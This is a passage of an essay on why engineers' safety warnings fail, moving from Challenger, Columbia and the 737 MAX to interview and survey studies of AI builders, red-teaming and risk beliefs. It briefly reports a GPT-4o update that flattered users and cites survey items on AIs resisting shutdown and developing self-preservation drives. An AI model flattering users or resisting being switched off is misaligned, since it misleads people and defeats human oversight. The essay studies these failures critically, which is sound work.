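According to the Commission, managers under pressure to keep to a schedule overrode engineers who knew better. Another explanation, which Astronomy magazine describes as dominant until 1996, was groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. But people argued for hours on a conference call, which fits badly with groupthink.

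The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger because she wanted a case of organisational misconduct, but the archives changed her mind, as she recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). She had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that three decisions she had taken for rule violations had followed NASA's rules exactly. A launch constraint, for example, required an extra review before the next flight but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was the signed record of the result. The words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared on charts for parts all over the shuttle because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge any remaining risk.

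Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because earlier instances did no harm. After a shuttle flight, engineers would find something unexpected and treat it as a possible danger. They analysed it, sometimes made a repair, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next shuttle returned safely, their conclusion became the standard for judging the next anomaly, which might be slightly worse. Each step was small and supported by an engineering analysis.

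She gives three reasons why this went on for years. First, the people working on the boosters came to share the belief that the joint was safe enough. Second, tight budgets and the norms of the engineering profession made it seem normal to trade some safety against cost and schedule. Third, the evidence shrank as it moved up through NASA, and a day of argument over thick packets of charts became ten minutes and two pages at the top review. The Commission had found an extreme case from early 1985, when an 18-page briefing that listed cold as a concern reached headquarters as a single page that didn't mention cold.

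Vaughan's most important finding for builder identity is that engineers and managers accepted the damage together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had declared earlier flights safe in charts they prepared. "We are all engineers by training," one NASA manager told her, "so by training we think alike". Vaughan argues that this training teaches engineers to expect limited budgets, respect hierarchy and value production. If she is right, Lund's engineering and management hats had more in common than Mason's remark suggests, and engineers' own judgments had helped lead to that night's launch decision.

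She also found that fifteen working engineers took part in the conference call, but the Commission heard testimony from only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly insisted that no engineer in the room at Thiokol ever spoke in favour of launching. But he acknowledged that some people had since said they supported the decision, so some of the silence may have been agreement.

Contrary to one of Vaughan's corrections, the Commission's chapter on the joint's history accurately reports a 1977 memo by the Marshall engineer Leon Ray. Ray wrote that "no change" to the joint would be unacceptable, not that the design itself was. The chapter also identifies Ray as the real author of the scathing 1979 memo, so the early conflict was at least as sharp as the Commission made it sound.

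### Does this excuse the managers?

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, argues that calling the Challenger launch a "mistake" hides the choices behind it and the people who made them. Much of his evidence comes from Vaughan's own book. She reports that top NASA officials deliberately weakened the internal safety system, which is hard to explain as a habit they gradually fell into. NASA also chose Thiokol mainly because it was cheap, although NASA's evaluators had ranked the company last of four on design and development. Allinson adds that even if the managers on the call followed the reporting rules, a warning that seven people might die was a good reason to break them.

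Allinson's case is strongest for the final night. Vaughan treats that night as a repeat of the earlier pattern, but the forecast was far colder than for any previous launch, and the people who knew the joint best were objecting. Years of harmless erosion may explain why managers found the objection unconvincing, but they explain less well why nobody mentioned it to the launch director. Mulloy's reason was that the launch broke no launch rule, so the matter belonged at his level. His reasoning illustrates Vaughan's theory well, but it is also the kind of excuse Allinson objects to.

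Boisjoly disliked the theory for a different reason. "You make us sound like puppets," he told Vaughan. Her theory explains the group's behavior better than it explains his, because he had worked for years in the culture she describes and had gone along with earlier flights, yet he changed his mind when he saw the soot.

Vaughan's and Allinson's views lead to different remedies. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan questions the picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the likely penalty. If people don't see that they are doing anything wrong, the threat of punishment will deter few of them. A company that agreed with her would change what its reviews treat as normal. Allinson would want named people to answer for each decision. An AI company could do both. For instance, a named manager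 could sign every decision to release a model with a known fault, and someone outside the product team could check whether the list of accepted faults keeps growing.

### Columbia: asking for pictures

In her 1996 book, Vaughan warned that replacing individual managers would not prevent another accident. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour (NASA, 2011). Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. Vaughan notes in *NASA Revisited* that the agency had repeatedly classed these strikes as an acceptable risk without a proper hazard analysis.

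This time, a group that examined launch footage noticed the strike and within a day had emailed clips of it around NASA and its contractors. The footage did not show whether the wing was damaged, so some staff wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. Investigators counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to their findings in Spaceflight Now. Wayne Hale, a manager, was among those who pursued the images, so this was not simply a case of engineers against managers.

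Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, could not find out who had made the request. She told the Defense Department's liaison, "I don't think we need to pursue this," according to Aerospace America. Managers concluded that repairs for any damage could wait until after landing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven crew members.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had, in effect, required the engineers to prove that the wing was in danger, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers needed pictures to prove the danger, but could not get them without already having proof. Lund had described the same reversal seventeen years earlier. Of the features the two accidents share, this reversal is probably the easiest for a company to check for in its own meetings.

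The Board also published an email that the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha drafted during the flight but never sent. In it, he called the decision not to seek outside images wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and he reminded his colleagues of the NASA posters telling them to speak up if something wasn't safe. He later explained that he didn't send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Rocha had noticed the danger and believed it was real, but like Boisjoly he went no further once he thought the decision belonged to a manager.

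Steven Wallace, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Aerospace America that Ham and other managers had suppressed open communication. Ham said at a press conference that everyone had been trying to do the right thing with the best information they had. The Board as a whole spread the blame more widely, describing both managers and engineers as "clearly overconfident". Its chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had kept the agency from accepting an offer of images, but the aviation journalist Tim Furniss reported that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome.

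The Columbia accident fits Vaughan's prediction, but it does not refute Allinson, because a second group of managers can also choose badly. It shows that knowing about an accident does little to prevent another like it. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that at a NASA lunch after the Board had reported, a woman burst into tears and told her, "I can't believe we did this again."

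### Boeing 737 MAX: two roles in one job

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused a piece of flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The main American account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in September 2020. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design even though it was vulnerable.

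People at Boeing had therefore noticed parts of the problem, but fewer of them seem to have been convinced of it than at Thiokol. The engineer had asked a question, and colleagues judged that pilots would cope. The committee describes nothing quite like the Thiokol engineers' opposition to a particular launch. The bluntest warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, who in June 2018 asked the head of the 737 programme to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Production continued. The crash investigations later focused mainly on MCAS rather than on the factory.

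The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf while Boeing pays them. Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, during certification of the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey did not measure how often anyone gave in to pressure, and people who had felt it may have been more likely to reply.

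Boeing's commercial motives were strong enough to produce this pressure even without builder identity. The company was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Both gave Boeing good reason to present the new software as a minor change.

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024 that there was a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had new policies and reporting channels by then, but employees still doubted that they could use the channels without retaliation.

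### How far the comparison with AI goes

Three accidents can show how a warning fails, but not how often engineers are right or how often managers listen, because accident reports are a biased sample. Investigators start with a disaster and look for warnings, so they find the ones that were right. They have less reason to study objections that turned out to be groundless, or launches that managers delayed because an engineer objected. Vaughan notes that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had previously started a two-month delay, and nobody overruled them.

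Warnings could easily fail in the same ways at an AI company. Suppose the red team reports a similar fault before each of five releases, and no harm follows. By the sixth, the product team may treat eleven failures in forty as normal. The engineer's manager may ask the testers to prove that the model will hurt someone, and the director who approves the release may see only one line of their report. In one well-documented AI case, OpenAI staff did not act on early warnings before the 2026 breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

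Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Boisjoly and his colleagues could point to 53°F as the lowest temperature anyone had tried, and NASA normally demanded proof of safety. The AI industry has no agreed standard for how many failures in forty are too many, so the engineer with the Thursday release has no rule to cite if she wants to wait, and she wouldn't be breaking one if she went ahead.

She also needs no licence to do her job, and no professional body can take one away. Many American aerospace engineers have no personal licence either. The more important difference is that a regulator must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Boeing's representatives at least had an official duty to weigh against their employer's schedule.

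AI also has little accident history. By January 1986, engineers had recovered boosters from almost every shuttle flight and measured the damage in thousandths of an inch. Harm done by an AI model may be hard to trace to the model, and people may disagree about whether it counts as harm. Without a record of accidents, a team can take a lack of evidence as a sign of safety even more easily than NASA did.

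AI engineers can test a disputed warning more easily than Boisjoly could. He could not launch forty shuttles in the cold to settle the argument, but a red team can repeat its forty requests, or try four thousand, within days. Repeated testing should resolve most disputes about faults that testers know how to trigger, but not disputes about harms that appear only after millions of people have used the model for a year.

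## What do engineers who build AI say happens when they find a problem?

Most of the engineers in interview studies say they noticed a problem and believed it was real, but couldn't get anyone to fix it. Like Boisjoly at Thiokol, they say a manager or client overruled them, or a deadline took priority. Researchers have also interviewed engineers who didn't see a problem, or who saw one and thought it was someone else's responsibility. These engineers are more relevant to builder identity, because a lack of authority doesn't explain why a person fails to notice something.

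### Aware of the risk, unable to act

Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. She used grounded theory, which means building an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. She presented the results in 2026 as *Who Governs the Builders?* (preprint: Vlasceanu and Collins, 2026, *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*).

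The engineers could readily name risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and found it in every participant, whatever their experience, employer or speciality. One engineer thought that all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised".

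Vlasceanu and Collins give five reasons. Engineers who work far from the users feel less responsible for them. Companies leave ethics to tools and checklists. Leaders reward speed over rigour, and commercial pressure erodes people's motivation. Finally, companies expect engineers to make ethical judgements they haven't been trained to make.

This list does not include pride in building. But an engineer who rushed a launch because she loves launching things would tell a similar story to one who did it for a bonus, and both would probably blame the company's incentives.

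In a survey of more than 500 engineers, those trained in their public responsibilities were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action, Goldenkoff and Cech report in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* If both figures refer to all the engineers in the survey, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17% more likely to act on it than untrained engineers who noticed one (1.52 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.17), so most of the extra action would come from noticing more. Vlasceanu says in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) that "training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference," which is hard to square with these figures and with her own finding that engineers lack training. The figures also suggest that awareness varies more than the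 Manchester interviews imply.

*The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* reports interviews with 40 developers, many of whom did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. This may not conflict with the other set of interviews. An engineer can probably list the risks of her system when an ethics researcher's questions prompt her to think about them. But with a release two days away, she might see only a list of bugs in the red-team report.

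Engineers have also changed what they count as an ethical matter. In company interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), every respondent agreed that ethics was useful, but one added that AI wasn't advanced enough to need much ethical thought, which few engineers could still say today. Developers at these companies tended to think of harm as physical and to place the main responsibility on users.

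### What becomes of a concern

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed record of what engineers do after they find a problem, in *It's about power*. They surveyed 115 people in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The respondents were software engineers of all kinds, with an average of 17 years' coding experience, though most of the interviewees were building "smart" systems. The survey asked whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what they did about it. Respondents mentioned military uses most often, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

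An engineer's chance of success depended on how much of the organisation's business the concern called into question:

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
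| A product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was used for surveillance | The product was already in use, and he felt powerless to change it |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it pointless to object |

For the problems at the top of this table, pride in making things that work helps safety. One interviewee said that for a software developer, quality "is the core of ethics", because an unreliable product makes the company's claims about it dishonest. A builder like that would want to know that a filter fails on eleven of forty requests, but might have much less patience with a report that the product should not exist.

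Agreeing that there was a problem often did not lead to a fix. One engineer objected to an app that would track workers on their own phones. His manager accepted that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, so the engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever a worker left the site. The manager said that was too much work. Of the three steps (noticing, believing and acting), the manager took only the first two.

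Some engineers did better by leaving ethics out of the argument. A machine-learning researcher worried that his team's facial recognition system could be misused to pick people out of a crowd. He persuaded his managers to build a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, arguing that the team was too small for the harder project. The new product was safer, but he had given the managers no reason to refuse the original one if they later hired more people.

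Others refused. An engineer working on hospital software would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management backed down and reconsidered whether it needed the update. Several people resigned, and in at least one case the client then cancelled the project. Another respondent turned down a contract, but the company hired someone else, and the respondent wondered whether taking the job and doing it badly would have been better.

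Engineers who took such risks often had money to fall back on. One no longer needed the salary because of a life insurance payout after their father's death. By contrast, an interviewee said that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't find a new one quickly. Another said that a director who couldn't fire someone under contract had warned that person that their career in the aid sector was more or less over.

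Fear of this kind seems common in AI companies too, although the best-known figure for it is weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The survey question covered safety, capability and accuracy together, so the 82% includes people who only kept quiet about an inflated performance claim. The reasons they gave included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing shares or options (40%), neither of which has much to do with identity.

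One result in *It's about power* bears on identification. Some respondents found it harder to object at a friendly company. One said "the boss was a friendly chap", and another mentioned the owners' attempts at bonding. An engineer who worked remotely felt less connected to his manager, which made it easier to take his concern further. Those who found it harder may have been less afraid of punishment than of spoiling a relationship they valued. Others said that trust and a common goal made it easier to speak up, so a close team could make objecting either harder or easier.

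The interviews give less support for a single builder identity across the AI industry. None of the participants who worked on AI talked about belonging to a wider AI culture. However, only one of the 21 interviewees worked at a large technology company at the time, and the survey closed a few months before ChatGPT was released, so staff at today's frontier AI companies may see themselves differently.

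### "That belongs to another team"

Some engineers believe a finding and still do nothing, because they think the problem is somebody else's. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus studied this attitude by interviewing 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). In modern AI systems, one group gathers the data, another trains a model, and a third builds a product on it. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus argue that engineers take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

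Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model and another turns it into a chatbot for teenagers. Even if engineers at both companies agree that chatbots sometimes harm teenagers, those at the first may expect the second to add filters, while the second assumes the model was already safe. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes a similar result within a single organisation, where nobody is answerable for the harm when several teams and levels of management share responsibility.

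Engineers could leave a safety problem to another team without being motivated by pride or loyalty. They divide software into modules so that each person can ignore most of the code, which is necessary for building large systems. But dividing responsibility the same way causes trouble. An engineer with a release due Thursday who is told about a problem with a filter might reply, honestly and perhaps correctly, that the filter belongs to another team.

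The evidence for group identity is stronger among people who build deepfake software, which can put one person's face on another's body in a video. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2022) examined how contributors to an open-source deepfake project thought about their responsibilities. The contributors drew on the free software movement's "Freedom 0", the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also believed that technology is neutral and that deepfakes were inevitable.

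All three ideas give a builder a reason not to intervene, and belief in the first is practically required in the free software movement. Open-source contributors usually have no manager to overrule them and no launch bonus to lose, so the explanations that fit company engineers fit them less well. The group's norms also had a benefit, since anyone could inspect the public code for faults. This helps with harm caused by bugs, but does little to stop someone from using working software to make fake pornography of another person.

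Even so, the contributors' beliefs may be partly correct, since they have little control over what strangers do with the code once it is public. People who already believe in unrestricted use may also be more likely to join such a project, in which case they didn't get the belief from the group.

Similar beliefs turn up in companies. Ruster reviewed the literature in *Responsible AI Practices* and identified four common barriers to responsible AI: perceived neutrality, limited power to act, modularity and organisational culture. An engineer who thinks her model is neutral may accept a red team's results but still blame the user for any harm.

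Teams also have unspoken rules about which criticisms count as relevant. In *Power and Play* (2024), three corporate teams and one activist team played a game meant to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. The study found that power within the group and ideas about what was in "scope" affected whether people were willing to criticise. The game helped some players find allies, but the researchers thought it unlikely to change any products.

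### Staff whose job is to raise problems

People hired to work on ethics at companies have a reason to speak up, but they may not have the power to change anything. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and two colleagues interviewed 25 people and observed workshops and training. They call ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because these workers had to build support for new practices inside companies organised around launching products.

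These workers faced three main obstacles. Product teams gave ethics low priority when a launch was near. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. An ethics specialist might spend six months winning over a product manager before the company moved that manager elsewhere. Individuals therefore took on the risk of pressing an issue themselves, and the researchers found that this was hardest on people from marginalised backgrounds.

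The obstacles in the study would slow down even an ethics specialist whom everybody liked. Product engineers could also have resisted these specialists because they saw them as outsiders.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. They had little authority over products, so they made progress by presenting their work as quality assurance or preparation for regulation, which product teams already wanted. This approach leaves out problems that are neither defects nor legal risks. For example, a chatbot could make lonely users lonelier without failing a quality check or breaking a law.

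Engineers' responses also depend on the kind of evidence they are shown. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues from 75 interviews with technologists that quantified evidence gives ethics work legitimacy, while people's lived experience of harm struggles to count as evidence at all. This is a failure at the second step, belief. In many engineering meetings, people would consider a report of "eleven failures in forty tries" but not a tester's account of feeling manipulated by the model. Engineers have some reason to prefer numbers, since a colleague can check them, but it is a mistake to assume that a harm nobody has measured must be small.

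In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig found that ethics-focused roles fell from 58% of jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance roles came to dominate. These are shares, so the fall could partly reflect growth in compliance work. Either way, a specialist whose job is to show that a product meets the rules has less reason to ask whether the rules cover the worst problems.

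### From a test result to a launch decision

Outsiders rarely see both a red-team report and the discussion it caused, so they learn how companies handle these reports from published procedures, leaks and a few admissions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and made a recommendation to the company's leaders, who made the decision. The testers therefore depended on other people to present their findings, much as NASA's booster engineers did.

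A leader can also set the launch date before the tests start. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Employees said the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

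The employees complained mainly about time, and their complaint doesn't show that anybody dismissed a test result. But having too little time can make a finding useless even if everyone believes it. If the red team needs a week to find a fault and the engineers need two weeks to fix it, a company that allows one week for both has effectively decided to release the model with the fault.

A year later, OpenAI described a case in which people did discount a warning. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily, and it withdrew the update within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. OpenAI released the update because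 of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Here the failure was at the second step. People with relevant experience had a worry they couldn't turn into a measurement, just as Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger of cold O-rings. Testers may well feel uneasy about many models that turn out fine, so it is easier to side with them in hindsight than it would have been at the time. OpenAI doesn't report in its account how often this happens. It also doesn't mention pride or loyalty, and faith in the measurements would be enough to explain the decision.

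Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 red-teamers from various organisations for *Organization Matters* (2025). The red-teamers described resistance and inertia around their work, and the interviews suggest that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. The researchers recommend red-teaming throughout development, when a team has more time to change course and less finished work to defend.

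Red-teamers may have a group identity of their own. For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models fail, and found that curiosity and fun were strong motives, with concern about harm playing some part. A product engineer who can reproduce a fault has good reason to take it seriously, even if she suspects that the red team reported it because it enjoys finding faults.

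### How far to trust these accounts

Most of these studies locate the failure at acting, but this depends partly on whom the researchers spoke to:

| Study | Who took part | Where things mostly went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Widder and colleagues | Engineers with an ethical concern about their work | Acting |
| Vlasceanu and Collins | AI and software engineers | Acting |
| *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* | People working on AI ethics | Acting |
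| Widder and Nafus | AI engineers | Acting, because the problem seemed to be someone else's |
| Open-source deepfakes | Contributors to one project | Believing and acting |
| *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* | Developers | Noticing |

*It's about power* asked engineers about concerns they already had, so all its participants had noticed a problem and believed it was real. The study therefore can't detect failures at those first two steps, noticing and believing. The researchers acknowledge that their sample can't show how widespread any concern is. People who work on AI ethics are even less representative, since noticing problems is their job.

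How engineers heard about the survey may also have influenced their answers. One of several invitations appeared on the Stack Overflow blog, beneath Widder's (2022) article *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it, it's how you use it*. The article encouraged engineers with unresolved concerns to vote with their feet and find other jobs, and "feet voting" later became one of the study's categories. But many respondents contradicted Widder's claim that engineers could change jobs with little or no loss of pay, describing how much they depended on their salaries.

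People also tend to describe their own motives favourably. "My manager overruled me" is easier to say than "I wanted to release it", and after a few years an engineer may sincerely remember a faint doubt as a firm objection. This bias would make lack of authority look more important than it is and hide the effects of identity. The bias has limits, because developers do admit to some unflattering things. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey by researchers in Oslo in which more than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

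Some engineers never talk to researchers. Even participants in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* hesitated about recordings and direct quotations, especially if they still worked in the industry. Engineers with strict non-disclosure agreements, who likely include staff at frontier AI companies, have more reason to refuse. Without them, research could miss some of the worst treatment of people who raise concerns. It could also miss engineers who reported a fault, saw a colleague fix it quickly and never thought of it as an ethical matter.

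Anonymity lets some people speak despite this fear. In Inside Track x Big Tech's *Where is the Law?* (2026), unnamed senior staff at the British branches of large technology companies accuse their industry of performative compliance and of silencing dissent. They write that they are proud of much of their work and want to stay in the industry, and that most people enter it to create products that "solve real problems". They sound like committed builders, and they took their criticism to regulators and the public.

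## Do people who build AI rate its dangers lower than safety researchers do?

On average, people who build AI rate its dangers much lower than safety researchers do. But AI researchers in industry give much the same answers as those at universities, who have no release dates to meet, so building products may not be the reason builders worry less. Surveys also include people who think there is little to worry about, unlike the interviews with engineers who had found a problem.

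Most of the surveys cover existential risk, the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Respondents are forecasting what future systems will do, whereas a red-team report describes what a model has already done. An engineer could put the risk of extinction at zero and still delay a release to fix a problem that a red team found.

### What 111 experts knew and believed

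In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how much they knew about safety research and how worried they were. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About 66% were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

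| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
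| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Only seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry seem to have rated the statements, even fewer than the percentages suggest. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7), and all nine industry averages are multiples of 1/14. The gap of 1.7 points between safety researchers and academics on the first statement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.3 points between academics and industry could easily be.

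Two rows fit badly with the idea that pride in building makes people dismiss danger. Industry respondents rejected the claim that safety work wastes time at least as firmly as the safety researchers did, although builders who resent anything that delays a release should agree with it. Industry respondents were also less impressed by their own field's methods, which the safety researchers thought could produce AGI. Professional pride would more naturally lead engineers to overrate those methods. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so some respondents may have changed their minds about the methods.

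Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from safety research. The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue human values reliably. Scalable oversight means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

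A third of the experts knew at most the name of the alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Academics and industry professionals had rarely come across the more theoretical safety terms. Safety researchers knew them, but they knew less than the others about difficult topics in machine learning, such as Markov random fields.

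People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

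A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Much of this correlation could come from safety researchers, who know the terms and are professionally concerned with AI's dangers. The questions also tested vocabulary, and people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly the idea the term describes.

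### Would knowing more change their minds?

If people are calm because they don't know the arguments about AI's dangers, learning those arguments should worry them. Field tested this by giving each participant one of four short passages. The first, by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wrote a leading textbook, summarised fears about alignment. The second was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again.

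Concern rose slightly after people read the passages, but the increase could have been due to chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, yet all the passages had similarly small effects on beliefs. Field thinks some readers may have been defensive, but one reader's complaint, about naive extrapolation from a graph, is an objection an engineer could make to any forecast. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. An experiment of that size could easily miss a moderate change of opinion.

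In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events), put it at 0.12%.

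Neither side moved far towards the other. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity at some point in the next thousand years, with a median estimate of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong.

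By the end, the participants had heard the other side's best arguments, so ignorance of those arguments is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Builder identity can't explain it either, since the sceptics were mostly professional forecasters with no AI system to defend. But both groups had already committed to forecasts and may have been reluctant to abandon them.

It is not yet clear which side was right in the disagreement that the 2022 tournament revealed. In a later assessment of the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute was still waiting for more questions to resolve before it could tell whether people who predict the next five to eight years well also hold different views about long-term risk.

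*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) offers a reason why more information might do so little. The study used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026, and compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists'. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or causes. Only 19% concerned current facts, half the share expected from how often guests mentioned facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, agree on the present state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

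Forecasts of danger depend heavily on forecasts of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two colleagues could therefore agree about how dangerous a given system would be and still give risk estimates that differ fivefold, because one of them doubts that anyone will build it soon. Field's industry respondents may have been less worried because most of them doubted that existing methods could produce AGI.

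### How career choices could create the gap

People's views about AI affect which jobs they choose. Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates who have each thought honestly about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They have read different things and come to different conclusions. None of them has a job yet, so their differences can't come from a wish to defend one.

Suppose each graduate's chance of going into safety research equals their estimate of the risk. Then 1% of those who put the risk at 1% become safety researchers, as do 30% of those who put it at 30%. The rest take jobs building AI.

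| Estimate of the risk | Graduates | Become safety researchers | Become builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 396 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| **Median estimate** | **5%** | **30%** | **5%** |

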